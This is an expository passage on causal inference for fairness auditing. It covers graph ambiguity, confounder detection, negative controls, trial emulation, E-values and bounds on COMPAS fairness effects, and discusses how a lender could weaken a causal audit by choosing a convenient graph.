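Data can refute the independences a causal graph implies, but a graph that passes this test may still be wrong about effects. Bareinboim and colleagues compare the chain X → Z → Y with its reverse, Y → Z → X. Suppose the first variable in each chain is a fair coin flip and each later variable copies the one before it with a 10% chance of error. Both chains produce the same distribution of data. But when X is set to 1, Y equals 1 in 82% of cases in the first chain and 50% in the reverse, where X has no effect on Y.

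Algorithms that search for a graph handle such ambiguities differently. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira et al., 2026) applied three of them to the Adult data, census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The PC algorithm drew a direct arrow from sex to salary, plus indirect paths through marital status, working hours and other variables. GES also drew the direct arrow from sex but found no path from race to salary. FCI, which allows for hidden confounders, found a fully directed path to salary only from marital status. An auditor's conclusion about sex or race could therefore depend on which algorithm they ran.

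Data from several environments can sometimes reveal a hidden confounder. Mameche, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2024), in *Identifying Confounding from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, start from the idea that separate mechanisms change separately. Suppose that

X = Z + noise
Y = X + Z + noise,

where Z is hidden and everything has variance 1. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1.5. If the variance of Z doubles in some hospital, the variance of X there rises from 2 to 3 and the slope rises to 1.67. Someone who cannot see Z finds that two apparently separate mechanisms changed in the same place.

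The CoCo method measures whether mechanisms change in the same environments more often than chance would predict, since one coincidence proves little. If two mechanisms each change in two of ten hospitals, the chance that they change in the same two is 1 in 45. If each changes in only one of three hospitals, the chance that they change in the same one is 1 in 3, so the method needs many environments. It also assumes that changes are rare and that no single event alters two mechanisms directly. A hospital merger that changed both the laboratory equipment and the prescribing rules would look like a confounder.

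Epidemiologists often use a negative control, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that shares its suspected confounders. For the influenza vaccine, one such outcome is death before the influenza season, because the vaccine cannot prevent influenza deaths before the virus arrives. In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), Lisa Jackson and colleagues found that vaccinated older people had 0.39 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people before the season and 0.56 times the risk during it. The vaccine appeared more protective before the season, probably because frail people were less often vaccinated. The lower death rate among vaccinated people during the season is therefore poor evidence of how well the vaccine works.

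Angrist's comparison of men's earnings before the draft was a check of the same kind. An auditor of lending could take applicants of different races with the same recorded finances and compare their home ownership before they applied. The lender could not have caused a difference at that point, so finding one would suggest that the records miss something about wealth. If there were no difference, the auditor could rule out only confounders that would also have affected home ownership.

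The most demanding check is to compare an observational estimate with an experiment. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues used insurance claims to emulate 32 randomised drug trials, matching each trial's patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as the data allowed. In the results, published in 2023, the claims and trial estimates had a correlation of 0.82. They agreed on statistical significance for 75% of the trials, and the claims estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval for 66%.

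If someone repeated an unbiased trial exactly, with the same number of patients, the new estimate would fall within the original confidence interval only 83% of the time, so that last figure should be compared with 83% rather than 100%. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could emulate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. They made this division after the main analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but it suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the trials and their emulations addressed slightly different questions, and less from hidden confounding.

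These results are encouraging for drug studies that use good claims data. They do not show that adjustment works equally well for bail or hiring, where the records may omit more of what decision-makers know.

### How strong would a confounder have to be?

When no check can rule out a hidden confounder, researchers often use the E-value, a form of sensitivity analysis that Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017.

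Suppose that a lender refuses 20% of applicants in one group and 10% in another, although their recorded finances are the same. The risk ratio, RR, is 2. Could an unrecorded factor, such as past defaults, explain the whole difference? Let the factor be a times as common in the first group as in the second, and let it multiply the risk of refusal by b. If a share p of the first group has the factor, and group membership itself has no effect on refusal, then the ratio of refusal rates is

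[1 + (b − 1)p] / [1 + (b − 1)p/a].

For given values of a and b greater than 1, this ratio is largest when p = 1, meaning that everyone in the first group has the factor. It then equals

ab / (a + b − 1).

The factor can explain the result only if this is at least RR. The E-value is the smallest strength that is enough when a and b are equal. Setting both to E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, or E² − 2RR·E + RR = 0, and the relevant solution is

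E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For RR = 2, this is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. Past defaults would have to be 3.41 times as common in the first group and multiply the risk of refusal by 3.41. If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger. For example, if defaults were only 2.5 times as common, they would have to multiply the risk by 6.

Analysts usually also calculate an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. If the interval for RR started at 1.3, the E-value there would be 1.92, so a much weaker confounder could make the result statistically insignificant.

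The E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so it does not show which confounders exist. An auditor has to compare it with a benchmark, such as how strongly income or another recorded factor is related to both group and refusal. It also describes the worst case. If only half of the first group had past defaults, and the risk ratios linking past defaults to group and to refusal were both 3.41, past defaults would produce a ratio of 1.63, too small to explain the observed 2.

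### Sensitivity and bounds for fairness

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Kilbertus and colleagues ask a similar question about counterfactually fair predictors. They consider additive models like the one for law-school applicants, which usually assume independent error terms. A hidden influence, such as a private tutor who raises both school grades and the entrance score, would make these terms correlated. Given a limit on that correlation, the method calculates how far the predictor could be from one built to account for the confounding. The user still has to decide how much correlation is plausible.

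Fairness measures that involve no causal graph can also be sensitive to biases in the data. In *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), Fawkes and colleagues applied causal sensitivity analysis to common parity measures on 14 data sets, allowing for problems such as inaccurate labels and selective samples. They found that even small biases could make a fairness assessment uninformative.

For example, suppose that in each of two groups, 1,000 people have no recorded reoffence, and a tool had flagged 200 of them as dangerous. The false-positive rate appears to be 20% in both groups. But suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in the second group did reoffend without being caught, and the tool had flagged 60 of them. The true false-positive rate in that group is then 140 out of 900, or 15.6%. If the first group's records are accurate, the true rates differ by 4.4 points.

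When the data don't determine a single answer, another option is to compute bounds. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) do this for COMPAS, the software that predicts reoffending, in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. They choose a causal graph using the FCI algorithm and background knowledge, then sample many models that fit both the graph and the data. The hidden variables could take any form, but a limited number of values is enough to represent them, such as 17 when there are four yes-or-no variables. The paper reports the range containing the middle 95% of the sampled results.

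The outcome is a risk score above 5 out of 10. These intervals, in percentage points, come from the summary table in the paper, whose text gives somewhat different ones for age and sex:

| Attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Age | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Sex | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

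The direct effect of age is the effect of making a defendant over 30 younger, while the indirect and spurious effects are for the opposite change. The interval for the direct effect suggests that being young raises the score, but it is 42 points wide, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The interval for the spurious effect is 58 points wide, and that effect could be positive or negative.

The interval for race is only 4 points wide, but it reflects uncertainty within one graph and would not widen if that graph were wrong. The chosen graph contains no path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption, and the whole observed gap of 25.4 points has to be spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim, studying the same software, treated prior offences as a mediator that race may affect. With an arrow from race to prior offences, part of the gap could be an indirect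 effect.

Rho and colleagues note that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race under their graph. They still argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair, because nobody has a full list of the variables behind it. An auditor who reported only the counterfactual result would omit the only racial difference that the data clearly show.

### Should uncertain causal claims govern decisions?

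In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) unintentionally make an argument against relying on causal measures. They propose that a lender publish a causal graph before using a model and mark which paths from sex to the decision are forbidden. Their causal harm rate is the share of applicants whose decision changes when sex changes only along the forbidden paths. They tested this measure on 10,000 synthetic loan applicants.

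With direct discrimination built into the data, the harm rate was 0.430, far above the study's compliance threshold of 0.05. Adding a hidden confounder did not change the verdict at any strength tested. But leaving the arrow from sex to the decision out of the causal graph reduced the measured harm rate to 0.012. A lender could therefore pass the audit by omitting one arrow, and it has an obvious reason to do so. A critic could fairly conclude that the measure is too fragile to use in deciding whether a lender has broken the law.

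The usual reply is that non-causal measures also make assumptions but leave them unstated. Demographic parity assumes that every path from sex to the decision is objectionable. Equalized odds assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, and Fawkes and colleagues' results show how much can depend on that assumption. On this view, a regulator who gives up causal graphs still makes the disputed judgments but no longer has the means to discuss them.

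In the simulation with direct discrimination, the lender approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women. Calculating these rates does not require a causal graph, so omitting an arrow from the graph does not change them. The reply is correct that calling the gap discrimination requires assumptions about how it arose. A regulator can therefore require both the raw gap and the causal analysis, and ask for an explanation whenever a large gap comes with a small measured harm.

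Kareem and Çeliktaş propose fixing the graph in advance. Each decision comes with a signed record that refers to the published graph, so the lender cannot respond to a complaint by claiming that its model was really using education or postcode. The lender can still choose a convenient graph at the start. They recommend expert review of the graph, and in their study two experts drew it independently and then resolved their differences.

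Zanna and colleagues want disagreement to remain visible after the review. Their principle of causal humility has four requirements:

- Analysts disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion.
- Others can challenge the conclusion on the basis of any defensible alternative graph.
- "Unresolved" is an acceptable result.
- The weight an institution gives to a claim, and the action it takes, are in proportion to the evidence.

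A document called a Causal Card records all this for each fairness claim and labels the claim stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. For the Adult data, the card would record that GES found no path from race to salary and that this finding depends on the algorithm and the variables available, not that race has no effect on salary.

The labels have no numerical thresholds, so two auditors could give the same claim different ones. Zanna and colleagues present the Adult case as an illustration, and it does not test whether a card would change an institution's decisions. An organisation could also use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Zanna and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that uncertainty may justify more precaution when serious harm is possible. They add that failing to find unfairness under one graph does not prove that a system is fair.

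Applied to COMPAS, their rules would limit what an auditor could claim from the narrow interval for race. The 25.4-point gap is a fact about the recorded scores, but the claim that race has no effect on the score is assumption-sensitive because it depends on leaving out the arrow from race to prior offences. A court that wanted to rely on this claim would first have to defend that omission.
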